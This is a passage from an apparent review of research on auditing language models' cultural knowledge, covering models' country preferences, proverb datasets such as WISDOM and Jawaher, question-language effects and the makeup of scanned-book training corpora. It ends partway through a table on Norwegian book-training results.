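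In 43% to 78% of cases, depending on the model, models chose a country where the language of the question is official. This may well be what the user wants, but it favours the largest country. Questions in Portuguese produced 7,719 references to countries where Portuguese is an official language. Of these, 6,199 were to Brazil, and the remaining 1,520 were split among Portugal, Angola, Mozambique and the others.

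With those countries excluded, Japan came first for five models and the United States for two, while Gemini 2.5 Flash named them equally often. In English, the eight models named Japan 2,893 times in 10,560 answers. Japan dropped to third or fourth place for politics and history. Models also named fewer countries in languages with little text online, averaging 157 different places in English and 38 in Amharic.

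To find out when the preference for Japan begins, the researchers compared eight older open models before and after instruction tuning, the part of post-training that uses example instructions and answers. They asked the questions only in English. Average mentions of Japan rose from 148 to 341, and those of the United States from 299 to 343. However, the untuned models gave no usable answer to an average of 243 of the 1,320 questions, compared with 13 for the tuned models. Per usable answer, mentions of Japan nearly doubled, from 0.14 to 0.26, while mentions of the United States fell slightly, from 0.28 to 0.26. The paper reports a growing preference for both countries, but by this measure only the preference for Japan grew on average.

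Tuned models named more places (149 on average, up from 116) but spread their answers less evenly. For example, a model that names Japan 81 times and 19 other countries once each covers twice as many countries as a model that names ten countries ten times each, but its answers are much less balanced. An audit that reports only the number of countries would count this as an improvement.

The researchers gave the two groups of models different prompts, because untuned models need worked examples to do the task. When they gave three of the tuned models the prompt with worked examples, Japan and the United States still featured heavily, so the prompt is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

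The Olmo models are especially informative because their developers publish versions from several stages of training. In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, mentions of Japan rose from 35 after pretraining to 395 after training on example answers, and to 478 in the final version. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, the large increase was in mentions of the United States, from 97 to 520.

Sahu and colleagues found that India was the most common place in the cultural prompts of Dolci Instruct, the instruction data released with Olmo 3. Anyone who had audited only those prompts would probably have expected the model to favour India. The answers in Dolci, which nobody tagged, may mention Japan more often, or the examples may teach a model to prefer places that seem interesting and uncontroversial. Neither study tested these explanations.

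### Comparing answers with what residents say

An even spread of countries does not show whether a model describes each one well. MacMurray van Liemt and colleagues compared models' answers about nine countries with survey replies in which residents described the "cultural artifacts, practices or other attributes" most important to their culture. A model sorted the replies into 11 categories, such as food, sport and religious rituals, to give each country a profile in percentages. The researchers then collected 425 answers about each country from each of Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and built the same kind of profile from the categories each answer mentioned.

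The residents' profiles were uneven. Buildings and physical spaces accounted for 45% of the labels on average, ranging from 32% in Brazil to 56% in Japan. Food accounted for 14% in France and about 1% in India. The models' profiles were much more even. GPT-4o and Claude matched residents less closely the more a country differed culturally from the United States, but Gemini showed no such trend. The three models also made almost identical errors, with correlations of about 0.97. The researchers attribute this to a bias in the data and methods that all three developers use, and conclude that switching models would hardly help.

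That conclusion is too strong, because the method makes similar errors likely. A survey reply might mention one or two things, while a model's answer can run to several paragraphs. If a model's answers mention six categories on average, no category can make up more than a sixth of its mentions, or about 17%, so the model cannot match residents who devote 45% of theirs to buildings. Any three models that write thorough answers will have fairly flat profiles, and subtracting the same residents' profile from each will leave similar errors, whatever data the models were trained on.

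The results also depend on how replies are categorised. One Indian respondent named the Ram temple in Ayodhya and Krishna's birthplace in Mathura, and the labelling model classified the reply as buildings and physical spaces, though the respondent may have been thinking of religion. The survey question also mentions artifacts first, which might encourage people to name objects and places. Values and beliefs had only a 7% share of residents' replies, below the 9% that an even split across categories would give. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that models neglect residents' values.

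Starting from residents' priorities is still a good idea. A fairer version would ask the model the survey question too, request an answer of similar length, and let residents label their own replies.

### When names pass for knowledge

A Monsieur Léon and a croissant make a story look French, whatever happens in it. In *Beyond Surface Cues*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined how far such details can mislead an audit. They analysed 89,253 sentence completions, stories and news reports about people in 18 occupations, written by 12 models in English, French and Chinese. A system of AI agents extracted cultural markers such as names, dishes, festivals and values from the stories and news reports, and rated how relevant each marker was to the cultural context linked with each language.

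At first the models looked culturally sensitive, because markers always scored highest for the context of the language the researchers had asked in. The researchers then trained a simple classifier to guess the source language from a marker. It was right 99.1% of the time with the original wording, 72.1% after translation into English, and 55.8% after they also hid the names, compared with 33.3% for random guessing.

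The first drop is unsurprising because Chinese characters identify the language. The second is more useful because it shows how much of the remaining difference depended on names. But hiding names can also remove cultural content. For example, a story may depend on a reference to one of Shakespeare's plays. The 55.8% result is still well above chance, so something other than names also distinguished the languages. The test shows that an auditor shouldn't accept names and wording as proof of understanding, but it can't measure how much understanding remains without them.

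Only 6.6% of the stories and news reports contained any marker that the system accepted. Either most of the texts could have been set anywhere, or the system missed many markers. The researchers did not measure how many it missed. Human raters agreed with 80% of its decisions about which markers to include. They agreed less with its relevance scores, which differed from theirs by about two points on a seven-point scale.

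Removing clues also works better in some languages than in others. In a related test, Feng and colleagues deleted names and words such as "she", then checked whether a classifier could still identify the main character's gender. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, its score for English stories fell from 0.999 to 0.634. For French stories it stayed at 0.994, because French adjectives and participles often change with gender. An auditor who checked the procedure only in English would wrongly assume that it removed the clues in French.

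One way to test a model's condolence letters is to translate them into one language, hide the names and ask people from each culture whether the letters still suit them. If a letter for a Ghanaian family differs from one for a Danish family only in the names, the model has shown very little knowledge of mourning in either country. A proverb benchmark needs a similar check if its wording reveals the country.

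### Choosing the language of the questions

In *LLMs as Cultural Archives*, Tonga, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that asking about a country in English often worked better than asking in its own language, such as Arabic for Egypt or Japanese for Japan. They had expected the country's own language to work best. They had GPT-4o produce statements about daily life in five countries in the form "if someone does this, that follows", and linked them into sequences, such as the steps from a proposal to a wedding. The result is a knowledge graph, a network in which each link records how two things are related. Two native speakers from each country judged a sample.

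| Country | Specific to the culture (%), English / local language | Correct (%), English / local language | Coherent sequence (%), English / local language |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 80.8 / 59.1 | 86.9 / 85.2 | 70.2 / 59.9 |
| Egypt | 56.9 / 13.4 | 89.2 / 82.8 | 96.1 / 89.9 |
| Japan | 72.7 / 55.9 | 88.3 / 83.4 | 42.9 / 63.9 |
| Indonesia | 40.0 / 42.1 | 81.0 / 70.7 | 72.2 / 73.9 |

For Egypt, the Arabic statements were usually correct but rarely specific to the country. This may be partly because the researchers used Modern Standard Arabic, the formal language that Arab countries share, rather than the Arabic people speak at home in Cairo. English usually had the advantage, but Japanese sequences were considerably more coherent in Japanese, and Indonesian did slightly better than English on two of the three measures.

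English was also not clearly better when the researchers gave relevant statements to smaller models answering multiple-choice questions about Indonesian and Arab culture. Statements in the local language raised average accuracy by 1.0 points on the Indonesian test and 0.4 on the Arab one, while English statements raised it by 0.8 on the Indonesian test and lowered it by 0.7 on the Arab one. But English sequences helped the models write more culturally relevant stories in English.

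Using such a graph instead of collecting material from people would be a mistake, because it contains what GPT-4o produces about Egypt, including any stereotypes, and a smaller model that learns from it will learn those too. Tonga and colleagues themselves advise against treating it as a formal dataset or using it in products without careful thought.

Other tests disagree about whether English or the local language works better. In *CulturALL* (2026), translating questions from their original languages into English reduced accuracy by 8.08%, to 36.4%. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) found almost no difference on average, but results were better in the local language for Spain, France and Germany, and better in English for Türkiye, South Korea, India and Japan. One possible reason is that so much commentary on non-European countries, including travel writing, is in English. If so, asking in English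 may draw on more material about a country but favour what outsiders have written about it.

*The Masked Advantage* (2026) offers a possible explanation for the conflict. A score depends both on whether a language gives the model access to the relevant knowledge and on how well the model handles that language. Local languages often give better access, but weak language skills can hide the benefit. Sahu and colleagues' detailed results fit this explanation fairly well. On everyday knowledge about China, the finished Tiny Aya model scored 49.9% in Chinese and 42.7% in English. On Ethiopia, it scored 12.1% in Amharic and 31.3% in English, so an auditor who tested it only in Amharic would badly underestimate its knowledge of the country.

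Sometimes models lack the cultural knowledge in both languages. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) found that six of eight models scored low in English, and that switching to Igbo made no statistically significant difference to the accuracy or richness of their cultural content. Gemini 2.0 Flash was an exception and did much better in Igbo.

The language of a question can also change the answer, even when the question doesn't mention culture. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) found that models gave culturally different answers to the same general request for advice in different languages. To separate the effect of language from the effect of naming a country, an auditor can ask each question in English and in the local language, with and without the country's name. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) tried this but couldn't separate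 the two effects for Nigeria, because its local-language version was also in English. Adding a Nigerian language such as Igbo would solve that problem.

*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* reports that models distinguished more sharply between societies when prompted in local languages. In a closer test of four societies, this extra variation brought two models closer to the survey results but not the other two, so larger differences between languages are not necessarily more accurate.

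### Auditing again after adding material

If the developer adds 2,000 Akan proverbs to an instruction dataset the size of the tagged part of Dolci, they would make up about 0.13% of it. A second audit of the data would show whether the proverbs survived filtering and the removal of duplicates. It might also reveal a new imbalance, with proverbs making up nearly everything the dataset contains about Ghana. A model trained on that data could start answering questions about Ghanaian banking with proverbs.

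The developer should then ask the model the original questions again, with the same wording and settings, and keep those questions out of the new training material. If the data now covers Ghana better but the answers haven't changed, more proverbs of the same kind may not help. The problem could be the format of the examples, or later training that favours other countries. If the answers have improved only in Akan, Ghanaians who use the model in English will see little benefit. If Ghana appears more often when the user names no country, the developer should also check which countries appear less.

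The second audit also needs tests unrelated to Ghana, because Tiny Aya lost five points in maths after extra training on cultural items. Results can vary between training runs by chance, so measuring small changes requires several runs. Where possible, the developer should test the model after each stage of training. The Olmo results show that a model's preferred country can change between stages, and testing only the finished model wouldn't reveal which stage to fix.

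## Collecting and labelling proverbs

If an audit shows that a model knows little about Ghana, the developer may decide to collect proverbs there. WISDOM, Chafik and colleagues' collection of 39,838 proverbs, is a good example of how to do this and of what can go wrong. Its 14 annotators each worked on their own language or dialect. Each entry has the proverb's original wording, its gist in the original language and in English, one category and a source. The annotators also added an English proverb with the same lesson when they found one.

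### Choosing communities and sources

A collector has to decide whose proverbs to include, and WISDOM's coverage is uneven. The last column below is the average rating that native speakers gave to seven models' explanations, where 1 is the best.

| Group | Proverbs | Share of WISDOM | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical and Modern Standard Arabic | 752 | 1.9% | 0.63 |
| Arabic of the Arabian Peninsula | 9,964 | 25.0% | 0.42 |
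| Arabic of the Levant | 7,939 | 19.9% | 0.46 |
| Arabic of North Africa | 7,385 | 18.5% | 0.41 |
| Europe and the United States | 11,152 | 28.0% | 0.67 |
| South and East Asia | 2,646 | 6.6% | 0.31 |

About 65% of the proverbs in WISDOM are Arabic, 28% are European or American and 7% are South or East Asian. None are in a sub-Saharan African language such as Akan or Yoruba. The Palestinian subset is more than twice the size of the Hindi, Kashmiri and Mandarin subsets combined. Smaller projects fill some of the gaps. *ProverbEval* (2024) covers four Ethiopian languages, and *Probing the Limits of Multilingual Language Understanding* (Thapa, Rauniyar and colleagues, 2025) introduces PRONE, a set of 2,830 Nepali proverbs.

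Chafik and colleagues deliberately left the collection unbalanced, because some traditions have many more written sources and trimming the large subsets would throw proverbs away. This is sensible for a collection but a problem for anyone averaging the results. For their main tests, the researchers drew 100 proverbs from each of 31 subsets. Since 19 of those subsets are varieties of Arabic, an overall score on WISDOM mostly measures performance on Arabic.

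Books, websites and speakers each supply a different selection of proverbs. WISDOM's 1,148 Syrian proverbs come from one printed collection of folk expressions from the Suwayda region, so they may be a poor guide to what people say in Aleppo. The Mandarin proverbs come from a published collection and concentrate on social, military and political themes. Comparing them with the Moroccan proverbs would show how two editors' selections differ, not whether Chinese people think more about strategy. The Mauritanian proverbs come from a government cultural resource, which might well leave out sayings that are rude about officials.

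Websites are quicker to use. *BRoverbs* (2025), a test of Brazilian proverbs, took the top five results from each of three web searches and found 196 different proverbs. This method favours sayings that are already popular online, which models are most likely to get right. A web page may also credit a saying to the wrong people, so it is weak evidence of where the saying comes from.

The age of a source matters as well. In *Beyond Understanding*, Attia, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) took 325 Egyptian idioms from a book published in 1949. They recognised that some might be out of date and chose 150 of the more familiar ones to test whether models could use them.

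Speakers can tell a collector whether anyone under 40 still uses a saying, which is hard to learn from a book, but a handful of speakers can't vouch for a whole region. *A Multidialectal Dataset of Arabic Proverbs for LLM Benchmarking* (Magdy, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) describes Jawaher, a collection of 10,037 proverbs in 20 varieties of Arabic. Its four annotators came from Egypt, Mauritania and Morocco, and they consulted speakers from other countries, including Jordan, Syria and the United Arab Emirates. For *MasalBench*, a test of Persian proverbs, Kalhor and Bahrak (2026) picked 1,000 well-known ones from a reference work with over 4,000, relying partly on their own familiarity with the culture. A model could do well on those and still get very few of the others right.

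For Ghana, a developer would probably do best to start with a printed collection of proverbs. The developer could then ask people of different ages, in several towns and villages, which of the proverbs they have heard, who said them and to whom.

### Keeping the wording and its variants

WISDOM's annotators kept dialect spelling, which preserves evidence of where a proverb comes from but makes some errors harder to catch. The team extracted the Moroccan and Jordanian proverbs with software that converts images of pages into text. In a dialect without fixed spelling, a letter the software misreads can look like a local spelling.

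Many proverbs also exist in several versions. Magdy and colleagues list one about slow saving and sudden loss that people use in six Arab countries. In Algeria, a camel eats in one bite what an ant collects in a year. In Egypt, Iraq and Libya, the camel carries off the ant's collection in its hoof. The Qatari version has a bird instead of an ant.

It is better to keep all six entries and give them a shared family number. Merging them, which could easily happen during data cleaning, would lose the Qatari bird. If they were kept as unrelated entries, anyone counting proverbs would find six separate pieces of advice about saving. Researchers often remove this kind of information. WISDOM's contributors merged near-duplicates in the North African subsets, and Attia and colleagues deleted the pronunciation notes and similar sayings that the 1949 book gave alongside its idioms. Removing such material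 makes sense for a test, where the same question should not appear twice, but it should stay in the underlying collection.

### Writing the gist

A gist that drops a proverb's imagery is easy to compare across languages, but it can leave out the reason people enjoy the saying. Arabic speakers describe someone who comes home with nothing as returning with Hunayn's shoes. In the story Magdy and colleagues record, a Bedouin haggles rudely with a cobbler called Hunayn and leaves without buying. Hunayn drops the two shoes at different points along the road and steals the Bedouin's camel when he gets down to collect them. "Returning empty-handed" is an accurate gist, but it omits the humiliation. Jawaher therefore includes longer Arabic explanations for 3,764 proverbs, covering the stories behind them and when people use them.

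A proverb can also have more than one meaning. Some English speakers use "A rolling stone gathers no moss" to warn against restlessness, and others use it to praise keeping busy. BRoverbs left out three proverbs because its researchers could not agree on what they meant. Leaving out such proverbs makes a test easier to score, but a collection should record each meaning and who uses it, since a model's users will include people who understand the same proverb differently.

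To find out whether models could write a gist themselves, Chafik and colleagues asked seven of them to explain 3,100 proverbs in one English sentence each. Native speakers rated the explanations of 310 proverbs on a scale of 1 to 5, and the researchers rescaled the ratings to between 0 and 1. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest (0.79), followed by GPT-5.4 (0.70), DeepSeek V4 Flash (0.64) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (0.55). Three small open models, Qwen3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, scored between 0.24 and 0.31.

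A score of 0.79 is just over 4 on the original scale, which the guidelines describe as mostly correct with a minor fault. Some of the lost marks were for style, because the raters also penalised repeating the proverb or using filler such as "This proverb means". Apart from GPT-5.4, the models were either small or from their developers' cheaper and faster ranges, so the scores do not show how well the strongest models of late 2026 can explain proverbs. The researchers point out that the scores also do not show that open models are worse than closed ones of the same size.

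Automatic scoring was a poor substitute for the raters. A program that measured how similar each explanation was to the human one gave GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 the same score, 0.45, although the raters' scores for the two models differed by about 0.15.

The Hindi scores are surprisingly low. Averaged over the seven models, the rating was 0.75 for English, 0.65 for Egyptian Arabic, 0.22 for Mauritanian Arabic, 0.17 for Hindi and 0.10 for Kashmiri. Low scores for Kashmiri are expected, but Hindi has hundreds of millions of speakers and plenty of text online. When the models had to choose one of 20 categories for each Hindi proverb, they were right 6.4% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing. The Hindi and Kashmiri subsets also each contain exactly 747 proverbs. A processing error that paired proverbs with the wrong explanations would produce results like these. Native speakers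 reviewed the data without reporting such an error, so this is only a suspicion, but someone should check the rows before concluding that models can't understand Hindi proverbs.

### Giving each proverb one category

A Portuguese proverb in WISDOM describes a person with a mouth of honey and a heart of gall. It could reasonably go under "Character, Ethics & Morality", "Communication & Speech" or "Appearance vs. Reality", but the annotators had to choose one main category. They could add a finer label, such as hypocrisy, but the test doesn't use that label.

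The models did badly on this task. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, chose the same category as the annotators for 35% of the proverbs. Its F1 score was also 0.35, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of a category's proverbs that a model finds with how often the model is right when it chooses that category.

A second native speaker categorised 100 proverbs in each of nine subsets and chose the same category as the first 56% of the time on average. Agreement ranged from 50% for Syrian Arabic and Italian to 75% for Tunisian Arabic. About 56% is therefore a fairer target for a model than 100%. In Italian, the seven models, including the weak ones, were right 45% of the time on average, so the best may have matched the official label as often as the second Italian speaker did.

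The models also had only the category names to work from, while the annotators had guidelines and discussed difficult cases at weekly meetings. Part of the score therefore depends on guessing the team's conventions. The models are still not good at the task, since 35% is well short of 56%, but the published figure understates their ability.

A simple improvement would be to let annotators mark every category that fits and count a model's answer as correct if it picks any of them. Researchers should also publish a human score next to the models' scores. Thapa and colleagues compared models with people on the meanings and themes of Nepali proverbs. GPT-4o was the best model but was still less accurate than people.

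### Matching proverbs through English

WISDOM's annotators linked a proverb to an English one only if both are normally used to teach the same lesson. Two proverbs linked to the same English proverb count as equivalents of each other. With English as the pivot language, matching the 31 subsets takes 30 comparisons between subsets instead of the 465 needed to compare every pair directly. Chafik and colleagues describe English as a practical index and say that it is not culturally neutral.

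The method sometimes works very well. For example, it matches a Portuguese proverb about a mouth of honey and a heart of gall with a Saudi one about a tongue of honey and deeds like colocynth, a bitter desert fruit. Few people could have searched both collections and noticed the similarity.

Kalhor and Bahrak built one set of 1,000 questions about what a speaker means by a Persian proverb, and another of 700 questions that ask which of two English proverbs matches a Persian one. If a Persian proverb had no clear English equivalent, they left it out of the second set, which tests cross-cultural understanding, and sampled another. The most distinctively Persian proverbs were therefore the most likely to be excluded from that test.

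Jawaher's translators provided English versions of 4,334 Arabic proverbs. They gave an equivalent English saying for 1,289 (30%), a paraphrase for 840 and a literal translation for 2,205. If Jawaher had accepted only proverbs with an English equivalent, it would have left out about 70% of these.

A link can also change what a proverb means. "The son of a snake is a serpent" is a Libyan saying about a child who takes after a bad parent. The obvious English match is "Like father, like son", but that carries no blame. Another Arabic saying, "This little lion is from that lion", usually praises both son and father. If annotators linked both sayings to "Like father, like son", the dataset would list an insult and a compliment as equivalents. A model trained on such pairs might use the snake proverb to congratulate a father on his daughter's graduation.

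One of WISDOM's test pairs has a milder form of this problem. It matches a Mandarin proverb teaching that people who have contributed nothing should not accept a reward with the French *On n'a rien pour rien*, "you get nothing for nothing", which only observes that people must give something to get something. Small shifts like this add up when a pair depends on two links. If each link had a 90% chance of preserving the lesson, and the errors were independent, the pair would have only an 81% chance of preserving it.

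The links to English are also more reliable for some languages than for others. When a second person looked for equivalents, the two agreed 97% of the time for French but only 59% for Mandarin and 60% for Egyptian Arabic. The average over nine subsets was 76%.

A pivot can also miss close matches. The six Arabic versions of the ant and the camel are nearly identical, but if English has no good equivalent, the English links don't connect them. Chafik and colleagues suggest using Modern Standard Arabic as an extra pivot for the dialects, which would solve this particular problem.

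Starting from English narrows the collection in a different way. For *Proverbs Run in Pairs* (2025), a study of translation, annotators gave equivalents for English proverbs in their own languages where they could. This method finds Bengali counterparts to English proverbs but misses Bengali proverbs that have no English equivalent.

### Why exact matches are so rare

WISDOM's hardest task was to produce an equivalent proverb in another language. GPT-5.4 had the highest rate of exact matches, at 1.4%. The published rates imply about 590 test items, so GPT-5.4 matched the expected answer roughly eight times and Gemini 3 Flash about seven.

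These figures understate how often the models give a suitable proverb, because a language often has several for the same lesson and the test accepts only one. A model that answered "The apple doesn't fall far from the tree" would be marked wrong if the expected answer was "Like father, like son". For the Mandarin proverb about unearned rewards, Gemini 3 Flash gave *On n'a rien sans rien*, a valid French proverb that differs from the expected answer by one word. Chafik and colleagues call this a success in their discussion of errors, but it counts as a failure under exact-match scoring.

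Old spelling also causes false failures. One expected Portuguese answer begins *Cada hum* and spells God as *Deos*, where modern Portuguese has *um* and *Deus*. A model that gave the proverb in modern spelling would get no credit. Preserving the source's spelling is right for a collection, but the test then needs a list of acceptable modern forms.

Exact matching does catch some real failures. For the same Mandarin proverb, GPT-5.4 answered *Tout salaire mérite travail*, "every wage deserves work", which is not a French proverb. Native speakers could tell these cases apart by judging whether an answer is a real saying with the same lesson and tone. The study used human ratings for the explanations but not for this task. Its automatic measures can't replace them, because all seven models had similarity scores between 0.78 and 0.83, including one that never produced an exact match.

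MasalBench avoids the spelling problem by offering two English proverbs to choose from. Eight models chose correctly between 65% and 79% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The same models scored between 90% and 94% when choosing the meaning of a Persian proverb in a dialogue from four options. Kalhor and Bahrak think the English task is harder because it requires cultural knowledge and reasoning by analogy. That is plausible, but they also say English equivalents for Persian proverbs are rare, so some of the matches they accepted may be loose. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote most of the dialogues and wrong answers, which the researchers then checked, and a dialogue written to illustrate a proverb can reveal the proverb's meaning.

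### Knowing a proverb and using it

A model may finish a proverb without understanding it. Liu, Koto and colleagues (2023) tested the two abilities separately in *Are Multilingual LLMs Culturally-Diverse Reasoners?* Their dataset, MAPS, contains 2,313 proverbs in English, German, Russian, Bengali, Mandarin and Indonesian, collected from Wikiquote and Wiktionary. To test memory, they removed the last word of each proverb and asked models to supply it. To test understanding, they put the proverb in a short conversation and asked models to choose between two interpretations. Models that remembered more proverbs were not reliably better at interpreting them. Most models that interpreted the proverbs well did badly when asked to choose what the speaker did *not* mean.

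Liu and colleagues then translated the Chinese questions into English, corrected the translations by hand and replaced Chinese names with English ones. The multilingual model mT0 scored 5.7 points lower on the translated questions than on the Chinese originals or the English proverb questions, whichever score was higher. LLaMA-2, a mainly English model, scored 19.4 points lower. The researchers call this difference a "culture gap". However, the English questions were about different proverbs, which may have been easier. The models are also long out of date, so MAPS is now more valuable for its method than for its scores.

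Attia and colleagues also tested whether 22 models could use idioms. They gave each model a sentence in Egyptian Arabic and asked it to choose which of two idioms fitted. For comparison, the models also chose between two explanations of each idiom, with and without a sentence that used it.

| Correct answers on 150 Egyptian idioms (%) | Choosing the meaning | Choosing the meaning, with a sentence | Choosing the idiom for a sentence |
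|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 22 models | 78.5 | 89.2 | 64.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95.3 | 96.7 | 85.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 88.7 | 96.7 | 63.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 48.7 | 62.7 | 44.0 |

The researchers conclude that models find it harder to use idioms than to understand them. The gap is large, but some of it could come from how the wrong answers were chosen. GPT-4.1 wrote the incorrect explanations for the understanding task, while a native speaker picked the incorrect idioms for the usage task by hand and may have chosen more tempting ones. The test used idioms, so it isn't direct evidence about proverbs.

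The same study found that models remembered English proverbs much better than Arabic ones but understood them only slightly better. On average, they supplied the missing last word for 75% of the English proverbs and 11% of the Arabic ones, but chose the right meaning for 91% and 87% respectively. The Arabic proverbs came from 20 varieties of the language, so some correct completions may have been marked wrong because of differences in spelling or wording. Models could also rule out a poor explanation without knowing the proverb, because they had only two meanings to choose from.

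Even people who understand a proverb may disagree about its tone. Three Egyptians labelled 198 Arabic proverbs as positive, negative or neutral, and all three agreed on only 105. Many of the proverbs came from other countries, which could explain some of the disagreement. Attia and colleagues tested models only on those 105, and the best model matched the agreed labels 74% of the time. If a collector records a proverb's gist but not its tone, a model has to infer whether it is praise or an insult.

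*Easy to Complete, Hard to Choose* (2026) tested 13 models on Italian proverbs and found that completing was easier than choosing. Attia and colleagues found the reverse in Arabic, where completing was much harder. This is probably because Italian proverbs appear online many times in the same form, while proverbs in Arabic dialects do not. *FFE-Hallu* (2026) gives models a meaning in Persian and asks for a real idiom or proverb that expresses it. This task is closer to what a speaker does, and a model can fail it by choosing the wrong saying or by inventing one.

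*VakyArth* (2026), a test in Indian languages, includes conventional remarks whose meaning depends on the occasion. In a Malayalam example, a young relative at a wedding takes a gift of money while saying that it wasn't necessary. Models interpreted the remark as a real refusal, as would a person who knew only what the words mean. Politeness requires the relative to say it while accepting.

Multiple-choice tests also can't measure whether a model knows when not to use a proverb. In Attia and colleagues' test, one of the two idioms is always right, but a person talking to a grieving friend can decide that no proverb would help.

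The right to use a proverb can depend on age. Ajadi and Oloruntoba-Oju explain in *Proverbium* (2023), a yearbook of proverb research, that Yoruba speakers in Nigeria traditionally introduce or follow a proverb with a phrase that credits the elders or asks their permission. Leaving it out can seem rude. A model would not learn this courtesy from a dataset that has only each proverb and its gist, so collectors should record these phrases too.

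### Recording altered modern proverbs

People also change proverbs for fun. A traditional Yoruba proverb says that Dada cannot fight but has a fierce younger sibling. In the modern version, he cannot fight, so he runs away. Another traditional proverb says that when two iron rods strike each other, one of them bends. Younger speakers have changed the ending to "there will be sparks", so the proverb no longer warns about conflict and only states an obvious fact about metal.

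Aderemi Raji-Oyelade calls these sayings "postproverbials" and treats them as playful creations of modern Yoruba culture, while Oloruntoba-Oju calls them "pseudoproverbials" and finds most of them banal. Ajadi and Oloruntoba-Oju argue that researchers have exaggerated their importance. They point out that published examples are few, often come from anonymous sources and may soon disappear, and that almost anyone could make one up, including a researcher. These are good reasons for caution, although Oloruntoba-Oju has a stake in the argument, having coined the rival term.

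According to the article, people commonly trace the altered sayings to school examinations in Yoruba. Students had to complete a proverb from its opening words, and those who didn't know the ending wrote something literal. Teachers and examiners found the answers funny and repeated them. One of the two authors collected more examples from a university class in 2021. One of these turns a proverb against borrowing money to buy fashionable clothes into a recommendation for pizza.

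The tests that remove a proverb's last word give models the same exercise. If a model finishes the proverb about Dada with "he runs away", it may not know the original, or it may have learned the joke from social media. An examiner can't tell which from the answer alone, but could find out by asking for the traditional version and then for any joke versions.

Ajadi and Oloruntoba-Oju discuss a Nigerian writer's lines about a person who borrows yam seeds at planting time and won't repay them after the harvest. The lines give an old Yoruba proverb about unpaid loans a new wording but keep its lesson, so the two scholars object to classing them with jokes based on proverbs. A collector can make the same distinction by recording a new wording with the same gist as a variant of the proverb, and giving a joke with a different gist its own entry with a link to the original.

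WISDOM accepts only proverbs that native speakers recognise as conventional, which would exclude most of the jokes. That rule suits a record of tradition, but a model that talks to young people in Lagos needs to recognise the joke about Dada. The collector should record where and when they heard it, roughly how old the speaker was and whether other people recognised it. If nobody else did, the collector can keep it as one person's joke and leave it out of any count of Yoruba proverbs.

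## Selecting literature and folktales

A million books are too many for anyone to check the way a native speaker can check a few hundred proverbs. Literature usually enters training data in bulk, from collections that libraries have already scanned. Publishers, librarians and scanning companies have therefore made many of the decisions about whose stories are included, often before anyone planned to train a model.

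### How a story gets into a book collection

A story can enter an open book collection only after somebody writes it down, a library acquires and scans the book, and software turns the page images into text. Usually the copyright must also have expired. An Anansi story that a grandmother tells in Kumasi may never be written down, and a novel published in Accra in 1995 is left out because it is still under copyright.

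*Institutional Books 1.0* (Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues, 2025) describes 983,004 out-of-copyright volumes from Harvard Library, which began scanning its books with Google in 2006. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger collection of text that is out of copyright or openly licensed. Old books and newspapers make up 886 billion of its 2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and most of the rest is government documents, scientific papers and computer code. The National Library of Norway has scanned almost every book in Norwegian, because publishers there must deposit copies with it. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that used 492,281 of the library's copyrighted books with the consent of rights-holders.

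| Collection | Languages | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Harvard's scanned books | English 47%, German 15%, French 13% of volumes | 61% from 1820–1920; about a third have no usable date |
| Common Corpus | English 48%, French 14%, German 6% of tokens | Books and newspapers at least about 80 years old; other material up to the 2020s |
| Norwegian copyrighted books | Norwegian; about a fifth are translations | Recent enough to be in copyright |

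Harvard's collection has more books in Icelandic (2,340) than in Japanese (1,850), and 0.3% of the collection is in Arabic. Common Corpus has 36 billion tokens of Latin but only 2.7 billion of Arabic, 2.2 billion of Chinese and 0.5 billion of Hindi. No language of sub-Saharan Africa is among the 30 most common in the Harvard books or the 50 most common in Common Corpus. Langlais and colleagues say they took cultural heritage material only from institutions in the United States and the European Union, but their list of sources also includes New Zealand newspapers.

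Even these counts need checking. A language-detection program found 539 million tokens of Nigerian Pidgin in the Harvard books, more than it found of Armenian, and 537 million tokens of Mozarabic, a medieval language of Spain that survives in very few texts. Both figures are probably wrong, so an auditor who trusted them would overestimate how much Nigerian writing the collection contains.

Finding the stories is also difficult because only 10% of the Harvard volumes have any genre label. The researchers' topic system puts folklore under geography and anthropology, so a developer who took only "Language and Literature" would miss many folktales. The researchers also provide cleaned-up text in only five languages, all western European. In Common Corpus, American and French newspapers alone make up 35% of the cultural material, so it may contain fewer novels than a developer expects.

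Choosing texts because their copyright has expired favours older works, including their prejudices. Cargnelutti and colleagues warn of racism, sexism and colonial attitudes in the Harvard books, and Langlais and colleagues built a filter to remove harmful text. A filter can remove a colonial official's insults, but it can't add the views of the people he insulted. Langlais and colleagues also used a language model to repair badly scanned text. On the worst pages it may rewrite the original, so some sentences in a Victorian newspaper could come from the model.

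Out-of-copyright literature can also come from outside Europe. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a Classical Chinese model that was trained on open transcriptions of pre-modern works. This was possible because people wrote those works down and others later typed them out, whereas no such texts exist for stories that people only told aloud.

Translation also limits which works a model can learn from. A model trained only on English text will not learn from a Russian novel that nobody has translated. Modern translations usually have their own copyright, so a collection of out-of-copyright works has to use old ones. A model trained on such a collection may therefore learn the *Arabian Nights* mainly from Victorian translations such as Edward Lane's, which leaves out passages he considered improper.

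### What training on books changed

The Norwegian experiments compared different kinds of books directly. De la Rosa and colleagues trained a base model on web text, official documents and out-of-copyright books and newspapers, and an "extended" model on the same material plus copyrighted books and newspapers. They also trained nine copies of the base model further, each on a different selection of copyrighted material. They tested the models on 28 tasks, including translation, summarising and general knowledge.

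| Copyrighted material added | Average change from the base model |
|---|---|
| All books and newspapers (the extended model) | +6.73% |
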